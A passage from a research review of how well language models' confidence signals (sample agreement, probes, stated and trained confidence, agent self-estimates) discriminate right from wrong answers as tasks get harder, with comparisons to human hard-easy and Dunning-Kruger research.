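$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{repeated}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,t \le 0.5.$$

(The few scores above 0.5 probably reflect differences between the samples that defined the errors and those that the detector used.) If $s$ is the share of all errors that repeat in this way, the overall figure is a weighted average:

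$$\text{AUROC} = s\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{repeated}} + (1-s)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{varying}}.$$

If agreement has an AUROC of 0.45 for repeated errors and 0.90 for varying ones, which are close to the measured values, its overall AUROC is 0.81 when a fifth of the errors repeat and 0.63 when three fifths do. So a shift can make agreement a much weaker confidence signal just by changing the mix of errors, for instance by moving the model to a subject where it often repeats the same wrong answer.

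Other signals also performed poorly on repeated errors, though less so. Probes fitted on a different set of questions had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79 on these errors. Tan and colleagues raised the range to between 0.79 and 0.88 by having a second model read the answer and fitting a probe to its internal states as well. The second model helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

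Agreement can also be uninformative before any shift. Campos and colleagues measured agreement by how far a model's internal states spread out across several programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, this measure predicted which problems the model would mostly solve with an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.88 for output probability.

### Stated confidence and whose answer it is

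A model's stated confidence in an answer depends on how the question presents that answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely it was that the answer was correct. They placed the same answer either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's.

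On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models were more confident when an answer was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the models gave a percentage, and 27 when they chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8 to 22 points. All four options were presented this way, including those the model would not have chosen, so labelling an answer as the model's own was enough to raise its confidence. The effect also appeared when the models answered without options to choose from.

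The questions stayed the same in this experiment, so it doesn't test harder tasks. It matters because where an answer appears in the conversation can easily change between testing and use. An overseer might choose a confidence threshold by pasting old answers into a user's message, then apply it to a model that rates its answers as it writes them. The model's confidence would be higher for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so more errors would pass the threshold unread.

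Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend always presenting the answer as the user's, which lowered calibration error. It is less clear whether this also improves discrimination, the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. If presenting answers as the model's own raised confidence equally for all of them, the ranking would stay the same, but the increase was uneven. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from near zero when the answer was presented as the user's to as much as 60% when it was presented as the model's own. That could push wrong answers above right ones, but the study reports calibration error and Brier scores, which don't measure ranking separately.

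### Confidence trained by reinforcement

Developers can also train stated confidence directly. *CALIBER* asks the model for one estimate before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The training target for the early estimate is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. The later estimate earns a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

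$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2,$$

which is highest when $p = q$. The model therefore does best by stating the true chance. But it earns these rewards only on the training tasks, here mathematics problems with numerical answers, and nothing forces the same habits to work elsewhere.

The researchers trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters and tested the later estimate on three other sets of questions: GPQA, trivia, and SimpleQA. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and the models answered only about 5% of them correctly. Each cell gives the value before and after the confidence training.

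| Test set | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.61 → 0.80 |
| GPQA | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.03 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| Trivia | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.30 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.67 |

Calibration improved on every set, a better result than Kadavath and colleagues got on new tasks with their trivia-trained predictor. Discrimination improved less evenly. On GPQA, the smaller model's calibration error fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC barely rose, so an overseer with a fixed number of reviews would have found hardly any more errors. The larger model improved on both measures. On SimpleQA, calibration error remained large after training because the models still stated far too much confidence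 in answers that were almost always wrong.

A competing method in the same study shows that a useless signal can look good on familiar tasks. The method collects the model's confidence only before it reasons. On mathematics, the 30-billion-parameter version had a calibration error of 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.51. Its calibration error rose to 0.19 on GPQA, 0.18 on trivia and 0.76 on SimpleQA. Given the accuracy on each set, a constant confidence of 80.5% would produce almost exactly these four errors. That figure is close to the model's 83% accuracy on mathematics, so the method looked calibrated there but not on the sets where accuracy was different.

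Swapping the two training targets had a similar effect. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower calibration error than CALIBER on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.53 compared with 0.30). Anyone choosing between them on the mathematics results alone would have picked the version that transferred worse.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models' stated confidence clusters on a few values, shared by right and wrong answers, even when training rewards calibration. The resulting ties between right and wrong answers push AUROC towards 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduces the clustering with an extra round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For one training method, this raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy from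 0.62 to 0.98 on mathematics, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 on general reasoning.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer than these studies to changing only difficulty. It fine-tunes Llama3-8B on the easy part of ARC, a school science test, then tests it on the challenge part and on other question sets. It reports that its method kept calibration effective, which is encouraging for setting confidence thresholds but leaves open how well the confidence ranked wrong answers below right ones.

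### Choosing before the hard test

Given the reversals in these studies, an overseer should choose a signal by how well it works under a shift, rather than by its score on familiar tasks. The hardest level has to stay unused until the final test, but they can create a smaller shift from tasks that people can still mark. For instance, they can fit every candidate signal without one subject or one moderately difficult level, then compare the candidates on the part left out. This will favour signals that stay informative under that particular shift. A signal that stays informative on a new programming language may still fail on a new kind of programming task, as the probes did, so it helps to leave out several different parts in turn.

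The comparison should always include plain output probability, because a more elaborate method can do worse than the signal it was meant to improve. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement among samples to calibrate confidence without marked answers. One variant based on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw token probabilities when the mathematics tasks changed, probably because the relationship between token probability and agreement had changed too.

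The choice also depends on what the overseer will do with the signal. For the smaller generative model in the financial study, the span signal ranked errors better on tweets, while agreement gave numbers closer to the true accuracy and would have suited a threshold better on average. Agreement also took about six times as much compute. Its worst failures were at the highest confidence scores, where an average calibration error can hide them, so anyone who uses it has to grade a sample of the answers that came out the same every time.

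## Measuring overconfidence as difficulty rises

Most tests of confidence on harder tasks use stated confidence, since researchers can get it from any model by asking. In most of these tests, confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as tasks get harder. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Noise in the confidence figures can produce the effect even without a bias. Many studies measure only the resulting loss of calibration, not discrimination.

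### Guessing an age at death

LifeEval, the graded test that Michael and colleagues built, changes difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables then give the actual chance. For a guess $\hat{y}$ and an allowed error of $r$ years, it is

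$$p = \sum_{i=\hat{y}-r}^{\hat{y}+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. The difficulty of a question is one minus the highest $p$ that any guess could achieve.

Between the one-year and 20-year levels, the true chance rose 82 percentage points, from 9.6% to 92.0%, but mean confidence rose only 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%.

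Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the true chance, and a coefficient of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. (This reading is approximate, because it assumes that the models' guesses are about as good as possible, which they nearly were.)

| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
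|---|---|---|
| Difficulty coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean true chance | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |

When the true chance of a correct answer fell by 10 points, reasoning models lowered their confidence by about 8 points and chat models by about 3. Claude Haiku 3 hardly lowered its confidence (coefficient 0.996). But the two groups overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, lowered its confidence more (0.192) than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.327), which the study counts as a reasoning model.

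The chat models' calibration therefore got much worse as difficulty rose, and the reasoning models' got slightly worse. The correlations are closer to a measure of discrimination, since they show whether a model is more confident on questions it is more likely to get right. But they pool all four levels and don't measure discrimination within each one, so a model could do well just by being more confident about a 20-year range than a one-year range.

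Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and in half of those from o3. Excluding these answers barely changed the average coefficients, which became 0.197 and 0.728. That check is weak for the three models most affected, because it left only 35 to 45 questions for each, and o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can do well without recalling the tables, because only one of its 751 answers showed strong signs of them and its coefficient stayed at 0.18.

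A more serious limit is that LifeEval's difficulty comes from chance, and the prompt states how difficult the question is. A perfect statistician would average only 56.8%, and most of the models came within four points of that, so they weren't failing for lack of skill. A model that fails at a proof or a program usually lacks some knowledge or makes a mistake, and the question may not reveal this. The reasoning models' good results could easily disappear on such tasks.

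*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In the study, models took a graduate economics exam and separately rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models recognised the hardest problems, but below that their ratings were barely related to whether they solved the problem. Adding a red herring lowered accuracy most when the model had rated the problem easy. These ratings measure difficulty, not confidence in an answer, but they suggest that models are poor at predicting which problems they will fail when the difficulty isn't apparent from the question.

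### Exam questions that test skill

Michael and colleagues also gave the models existing exams, where difficulty does depend on skill. The table compares reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school equivalent.

| Model | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
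| Claude Haiku 3 | 88% | 68% | 29% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 79% | 36% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98% | 84% | 42% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| o3 | 98% | 76% | 97% | 82% |

For the first three models, accuracy was at least 55 points lower on the logic puzzles, but confidence was at most 3 points lower, and GPT-4o's was higher. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had adjusted its confidence well on LifeEval, where the prompt stated the odds. The puzzles were easy for DeepSeek-R1 and o3, so their results don't show how they behave on questions that are hard for them.

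The comparison shows a large loss of calibration but doesn't measure discrimination. The subject and the number of answer options also change along with the difficulty. Only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles remained after the researchers dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in a usable form.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested twelve models on a standard and a hard set of tasks. Overconfidence was higher on the hard set for all twelve, by 12 to 40 points. The GPT model went from 11 points of overconfidence to 37, and the Claude model went from 3 points of underconfidence to 20 of overconfidence. These averages again show that calibration got worse, but they can't show whether the models' confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

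### Asking for confidence without an answer

If producing an answer makes a model more confident, asking for its confidence separately might help. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested this on three models from 2024, using physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school and college level (from MMLU) and expert level (from GPQA).

In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, the researchers show the model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly. They then request the answers in a separate prompt. For comparison, they also had the model answer ten questions and then estimate its score, which keeps the questions grouped but puts the answers before the estimate. The table gives GPT-4o's calibration error, averaged here over the three subjects.

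| Level | Confidence with each answer | Ten answers, then a score | Score without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| College | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Expert | 37% | 28% | 16% |

With the usual method, calibration error tripled from high school to expert level, while accuracy fell from 82% to 49%. Leaving out the answers made little difference at the easier levels but greatly reduced the error at the expert level. Part of that reduction came from asking about ten questions at once, since the error is also lower in the middle column than in the first.

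The method worsened calibration on some easy subjects. On college biology, calibration error rose from 4% to 17% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 1% to 17% for Llama-3-70B. Xu and colleagues found that these two models' confidence varied fairly little with their accuracy. Much of their improvement on hard subjects therefore probably came from lower confidence estimates on all subjects, which makes a model underconfident where it does well.

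GPT-4o's estimates were more sensitive to difficulty. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, it stated 87% confidence with its answers and got 31% right. When estimating without answering, it expected to get 25% right and got 36%. (Xu and colleagues give a calibration error of 6% for the second case, but the gap between those two averages means that it must be at least 11%.)

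The study also asks for only one estimate per ten questions, so if the model estimates that it got six right, an overseer can't tell which four to check. The study shows that calibration is lost on hard questions and can be partly restored, but it doesn't measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Brazilian entrance exams

Godoy (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Alvorada-Bench*. He tested twenty models on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams, using three prompts, and had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 10. When models reported the highest confidence, more than 90% of their answers were right, and accuracy fell steadily as reported confidence fell. Godoy describes the models as well calibrated and suggests using their confidence to decide which answers people should check.

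This large test covered a wide range of models, and it supports using confidence on ordinary exam questions. But most of the questions were not very hard for the models, which averaged 81% accuracy. LifeEval and the other graded tests also found smaller errors, or underconfidence, on easier questions. The exams are also public and go back to 1981, so the models may have seen many of the answers in training, as Godoy acknowledges.

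The entrance exams of two engineering institutes were much harder than the national exam, with accuracy of 68% and 61% compared with 86%, but Godoy reports calibration only for all the exams together. The engineering questions make up 19% of the total. If models were 20 points overconfident on those and 5 points underconfident on the rest, average overconfidence would be close to zero.

The steady fall in accuracy is evidence of discrimination across the whole collection. Some of that fall could come from models giving lower confidence to the engineering exams as a group, or from weaker models being less confident overall. Alvorada-Bench therefore shows no loss of either property, but it doesn't test for such a loss at its hardest level.

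### Coding agents before, during and after the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Three models attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it.

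The agent gave one estimate before the work, based on the task description and the existing code. It gave a second afterwards, when it could also see the finished patch. For the third, it had the same information as for the second but was prompted to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
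| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models had poor calibration and weak discrimination. But every task came from the same benchmark, with no easier level for comparison, so the study can't show how much either declined as tasks got harder.

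Seeing the finished patch didn't help the agents tell success from failure. AUROC was higher before the work than after it for all three models, although the differences were well within the uncertainty. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from what makes the task difficult. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent's initial confidence was 45% because it wasn't sure of a setting's exact name. Its confidence rose to 82% after it read a neat patch, but the patch failed.

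The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest calibration error of these three kinds of estimate for every model. Compared with ordinary review, it cut the error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Averaged over the models, an overseer who accepts everything rated 70% or higher would accept 72% of failed tasks after ordinary review and 45% after the bug-finding prompt.

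For GPT, though, the prompt lowered confidence almost equally on successes and failures, by 11 and 12 points. The researchers got a much lower calibration error, 0.01, by keeping the ordinary reviews and applying Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to the actual success rate. Because the AUROC was only 0.58, that curve is probably nearly flat and gives most tasks a confidence close to 35%. The adjusted confidence would then match the success rate on average but be almost useless for choosing which patches to read. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, as a reviewer would want, but 100 tasks were too few to establish the difference.

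Estimates made during the work show the same problem. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Because it was falling past the true success rate of 27%, calibration error at the halfway point was only 0.19, lower than for any of Claude's estimates before or after the work. But AUROC at that point was 0.52, close to chance, because Claude's estimates had fallen for nearly every task, including the ones it went on to solve.

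### When confidence only measures the length of a run

Agents can also state their confidence at every step, and the overseer must then combine these numbers into one. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested several ways to combine them with five models. The tasks included online shopping (WebShop), household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and errands on copies of real websites (REAL). GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

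One way to combine the agent's confidence scores from each step is to multiply them. On the household chores, the product appeared to predict success very well, with an AUROC of 0.91 for GPT-5.1 under the simplest prompt. Matsnev then replaced each step's score with a random number between 0 and 1. He also tried a score equal to one divided by the number of steps.

| Score (AUROC) | Shopping | Household chores | Websites |
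|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| One divided by number of steps | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

On the chores, both substitutes did slightly better than the agent's own confidence. Failed attempts usually took more steps, and a product gets smaller with each one. An agent that always states 90% would end up at 35% after ten steps and 4% after thirty. (Matsnev's formula also takes a root that should remove most of this effect, but the published scores look like those of a plain product. On the chores, the random version has a Brier score of 0.56 with a success rate of 57.5%, which is roughly what scores close to zero would produce.)

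The confidence stated at the last step doesn't shrink automatically in this way. Its AUROC was 0.86 on shopping and 0.85 on chores, so the agent's confidence was probably informative there, although an agent may also become less confident simply because a run is long. On the websites, the AUROC was 0.42, no better than guessing. A different prompt, which also asked the agent whether the request was clear, raised the website AUROC to 0.73, but the agent then completed only 19% of the tasks.

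In Matsnev's results, calibration is poor throughout, and discrimination varies greatly with the benchmark and the prompt. The results don't show that difficulty caused this variation, because the benchmarks also involve different kinds of work.

Comparing attempts early in a run avoids the problem of length. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* includes a baseline that uses only the number of steps an agent has taken. Over whole runs, this baseline can match or beat real confidence, but over the first three steps its AUROC is about 0.5, which is chance level. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task, an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 over those three steps and 0.76 over all steps, so some of its confidence reflected how the attempt was going. Its confidence was much less informative at the very first step. In a check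 where the agent always chose its most probable output, it stated exactly 50% at that step on every task.

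## Using the human findings to interpret the pattern

Psychologists found long ago that people are overconfident on hard questions, but they still disagree about whether this means people can't recognise their own errors. Much of the disagreement is about the arithmetic of comparing confidence with accuracy, which is the same for models as for people. The psychological explanations are harder to apply to models, because a model has no obvious counterpart to a flattering self-image or a wish to look competent.

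### The hard-easy effect in people

In the standard experiment, a person answers a two-choice question, such as which of two countries has more inhabitants, and states a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on question sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Researchers at first looked for the cause in how people think, such as a habit of recalling mainly the evidence for the answer they have chosen.

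Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, set out to reconcile one line of research that usually found underconfidence with another that usually found overconfidence. They showed that random error can produce both from the same judgements. Suppose people have an accurate sense of their chance of being right but report it with some error. Many answers reported at 95% are there because error raised a lower figure, so fewer than 95% of them are right and people look overconfident. But when the true chance is 95%, error can lower the report much more than it can raise it, because the scale stops at 100%. The average report for those questions is therefore below 95%, and the same people look underconfident. Harvey (1997) objected that this kind of account uses "overconfidence" for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set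 out to explain.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, distinguished three ways a hard-easy effect can appear without any bias in thinking. The first is reporting error, which at either end of the scale mostly pushes reported confidence towards the middle. The second is luck. If someone who would normally get 75% happens to get 80% on a short test, the extra 5 points raise their accuracy and lower their measured overconfidence by the same amount, so across many short tests overconfidence will seem to fall as accuracy rises. The third is regression to the mean. Because confidence and accuracy are only loosely correlated, question sets with extreme accuracy tend to have less extreme confidence.

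They then estimated how much of the effect the first two, reporting error and luck, could explain. In 17 sets of results from their own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for both, the rise was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7. They describe the effect as nearly eliminated, although the interval does not rule out a real effect of moderate size.

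The choice of questions also mattered. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from questions that experimenters selected with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. Most of the overconfidence in the literature may therefore come from experimenters' tendency to choose misleading questions. Similarly, a test made of questions that other models failed can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Difficulty explains only part of the difference between the two groups, because where accuracy was about 65% in both, overconfidence was still 10 points on selected questions and 5 on random ones.

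### How overconfidence can rise while the ranking stays the same

A short derivation shows why the effect is so common. Suppose a model's right answers have an average confidence of $c_R$ and its wrong answers an average of $c_W$, and that both averages are the same at every level of difficulty. At a level where accuracy is $A$, mean confidence is

$$A\,c_R + (1-A)\,c_W = c_W + (c_R - c_W)\,A.$$

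This is a straight line, $a + bA$, with $a = c_W$ and $b = c_R - c_W$. Subtracting accuracy gives

$$\text{overconfidence} = a - (1-b)\,A.$$

The slope $b$ is below 1 unless the model gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. For any other model of this kind, overconfidence has to rise as accuracy falls.

For example, a model might give each answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%. If, at every level, it gives 90% to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, then $a$ is 0.72 and $b$ is 0.12.

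| Accuracy at the level | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC | Share right when it says 90% | Share right when it says 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | −7 points | 0.70 | 95% | 75% |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points | 0.70 | 67% | 25% |
| 20% | 74% | 54 points | 0.70 | 33% | 8% |

Overconfidence rises by about 60 points from the easiest level to the hardest, but the model stays exactly as good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

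The slope is also a poor measure of discrimination. In the earlier example, the model's confidence is 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. Its $b$ is only 0.05, so its overconfidence would rise steeply with difficulty, yet its AUROC is 1.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved a more general version that doesn't need constant averages. If accuracy $d$ and mean confidence $f$ vary from test to test, a hard-easy effect appears exactly when

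$$\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d,f) < \text{sd}(d),$$

where sd is the standard deviation. Dividing both sides by $\text{sd}(d)$ turns this into the condition that the best-fitting line of confidence on accuracy has a slope below 1. Merkle found that almost every realistic judge meets the condition. It holds for a judge who states the exact chance of being right on every question, because of luck in short tests, and for one who picks confidence figures at random. The presence of the effect therefore can't distinguish the two.

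For language models, the mean confidence and true chance at the hardest and easiest levels of LifeEval, the life-expectancy test, give a rough line:

$$b = \frac{80.5 - 34.2}{92.0 - 9.6} \approx 0.56, \qquad a \approx 34.2 - 0.56 \times 9.6 \approx 29 \text{ points}.$$

The line crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at $a/(1-b)$, or about 66% accuracy. It is calculated from just two points, both averages over eleven models, so it would fit them exactly whatever the true relationship. The individual models also differ widely.

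Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise in the confidence figures, but some of the explanations for human results can't apply to LifeEval. Luck doesn't affect its accuracy figures, because the life tables directly give each guess's chance of being right. Reporting error as large as people's is also too small to explain the models' overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues estimated the variance of that error at 0.02, which means a typical error of about 14 points. If a model made errors of that size around a true chance of 9.6%, and every report below zero became zero, its average confidence would be about 12%, far below the 34% that models stated.

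Most of the gap must come either from reports that are noisier than people's or from confidence that responds too weakly to the stated odds. The second explanation is much more plausible for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence barely moved. Michael and colleagues also mention a cause specific to models. If human raters prefer assured answers, training on their preferences may raise stated confidence. Raising it equally for every answer would increase $a$ but leave $b$ and the ranking unchanged.

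### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Unlike the hard-easy effect, which is a difference between tasks, the Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference between people. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested university students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate how they had done relative to others. The lowest-scoring quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognise a right answer as to produce one, so unskilled people can't see their own mistakes. In support of this, they found that training in logic helped low scorers judge their earlier performance more accurately.

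If the same were true of models, confidence would stop separating right answers from wrong ones once tasks became too hard. This loss of discrimination would be a much worse problem for an overseer than rising overconfidence. But the best-known evidence, a graph of estimated against actual performance, doesn't establish such a loss.

The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* explains why. Researchers use the same test score twice, first to rank people and then to decide whether they overestimated themselves. A bad day can therefore put someone in the bottom group and also make their self-estimate look inflated. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, added the better-than-average effect, most people's tendency to rate themselves above the middle. In the line above, this tendency raises $a$, and a weak correlation between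 estimated and actual performance lowers $b$. Together they produce large overestimates at the bottom and small underestimates at the top. In their replication, Krueger and Mueller found no measure of insight that explained the errors, and the asymmetry disappeared when they statistically removed either effect.

Researchers later tested for effects that regression alone wouldn't produce. If unskilled people have less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around their real ability than skilled people's do. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested this on intelligence scores from 929 people and found no significant difference in scatter. According to *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021), a statistics blog post that lists their paper among several others, researchers have been making this criticism in leading journals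 for nearly twenty years. In a test reported in an article on Social Science Space, nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well.

In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) paid 410 participants to solve anagrams at three levels of difficulty. Participants were underconfident at first, when the task was new but easy, and overconfident about the harder levels. A model of how people estimate their own ability can account for both this result and the Dunning-Kruger pattern. It assumes that people update sensibly on experience, but that their doubts pull each estimate away from what they initially believed. In this model, uncertainty about one's own ability is enough to produce the pattern.

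Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) came closest to testing Kruger and Dunning's claim directly. They modelled people as estimating their score from an imperfect sense of which answers were right. In one version of the model, this sense was equally good at every skill level, and in the other it was worse in low performers. The second version fitted better in large samples of people answering grammar and logic questions. This is evidence that low performers really are somewhat worse at judging their answers in those two areas, and it doesn't depend on the familiar graph of estimated against actual scores.

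Kruger and Dunning's figures are also a poor guide to how large a model's overconfidence should be, because their percentiles measure standing relative to others, while a model's stated probability concerns only whether its own answer is right. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating one's own performance from overrating oneself relative to others. The two can move in opposite directions, since people on a hard test often overestimate their score while believing they did worse than others.

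### Claims of a Dunning-Kruger effect in models

Early comparisons between models and people were loose. In *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023) gave several models 40 questions each. GPT-4 was highly confident on all 40 and got 25 right. They called this reminiscent of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but not definitive evidence of it. The result shows overconfidence, but not that a lack of skill caused it.

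Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared five models with paid online participants more carefully. They used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People got 66% right and thought they had got 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, but all the models were far more overconfident. Their overconfidence ranged from 20 points for o1 to 60 points for GPT-3.5. The models' average confidence was very similar, so nearly all the variation in overconfidence came from differences in accuracy. This is the line above with $b$ close to 0, and it would appear whether or not each model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

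The claim of a Dunning-Kruger effect is based on another result, how accuracy changes as confidence falls. A 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, but only about 5 points for people. People who were certain were right 81% of the time, and those who said 50% were right 54% of the time. People's overconfidence therefore shrank as their confidence fell, while the models' grew. Sun and colleagues suggest that models cannot detect what was missing from their training data.

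A steep slope of this kind means that a small drop in the model's confidence goes with a large drop in accuracy. That is bad for calibration, but it isn't a sign of poor insight. How well confidence predicts correctness also depends on how much the confidence figures vary. At equal accuracy, a slope of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 4 points gives the same correlation between confidence and correctness as a slope of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 20. These spreads are illustrative, but the contrast is realistic, since about 35% of the human answers came with 50% confidence, while in the study 80% to 90% counts as low confidence for a model. An overseer could correct the models' figures by stretching the scale, which would leave AUROC unchanged.

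The pattern of differences between models also doesn't fit the analogy. GPT-4o and o1, two of the most accurate models, had the steepest slopes, which Sun and colleagues interpreted as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect. If Kruger and Dunning's claim applied to models, the least skilled ones would have the least insight into their own performance.

A finding more directly relevant to review is that participants who saw a model's answer before revising their own became 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 if they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy further. People and models were also unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence figures, so people's uncertainty about a question is a poor guide to a model's.

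*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Overconfidence was higher in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, and in weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3. Again, both patterns would appear whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. The study also sorts languages by the same accuracy scores that it subtracts from confidence, so chance errors in languages with few questions could exaggerate the trend. Using half of the questions to sort the languages and the other half to measure overconfidence would remove that problem.

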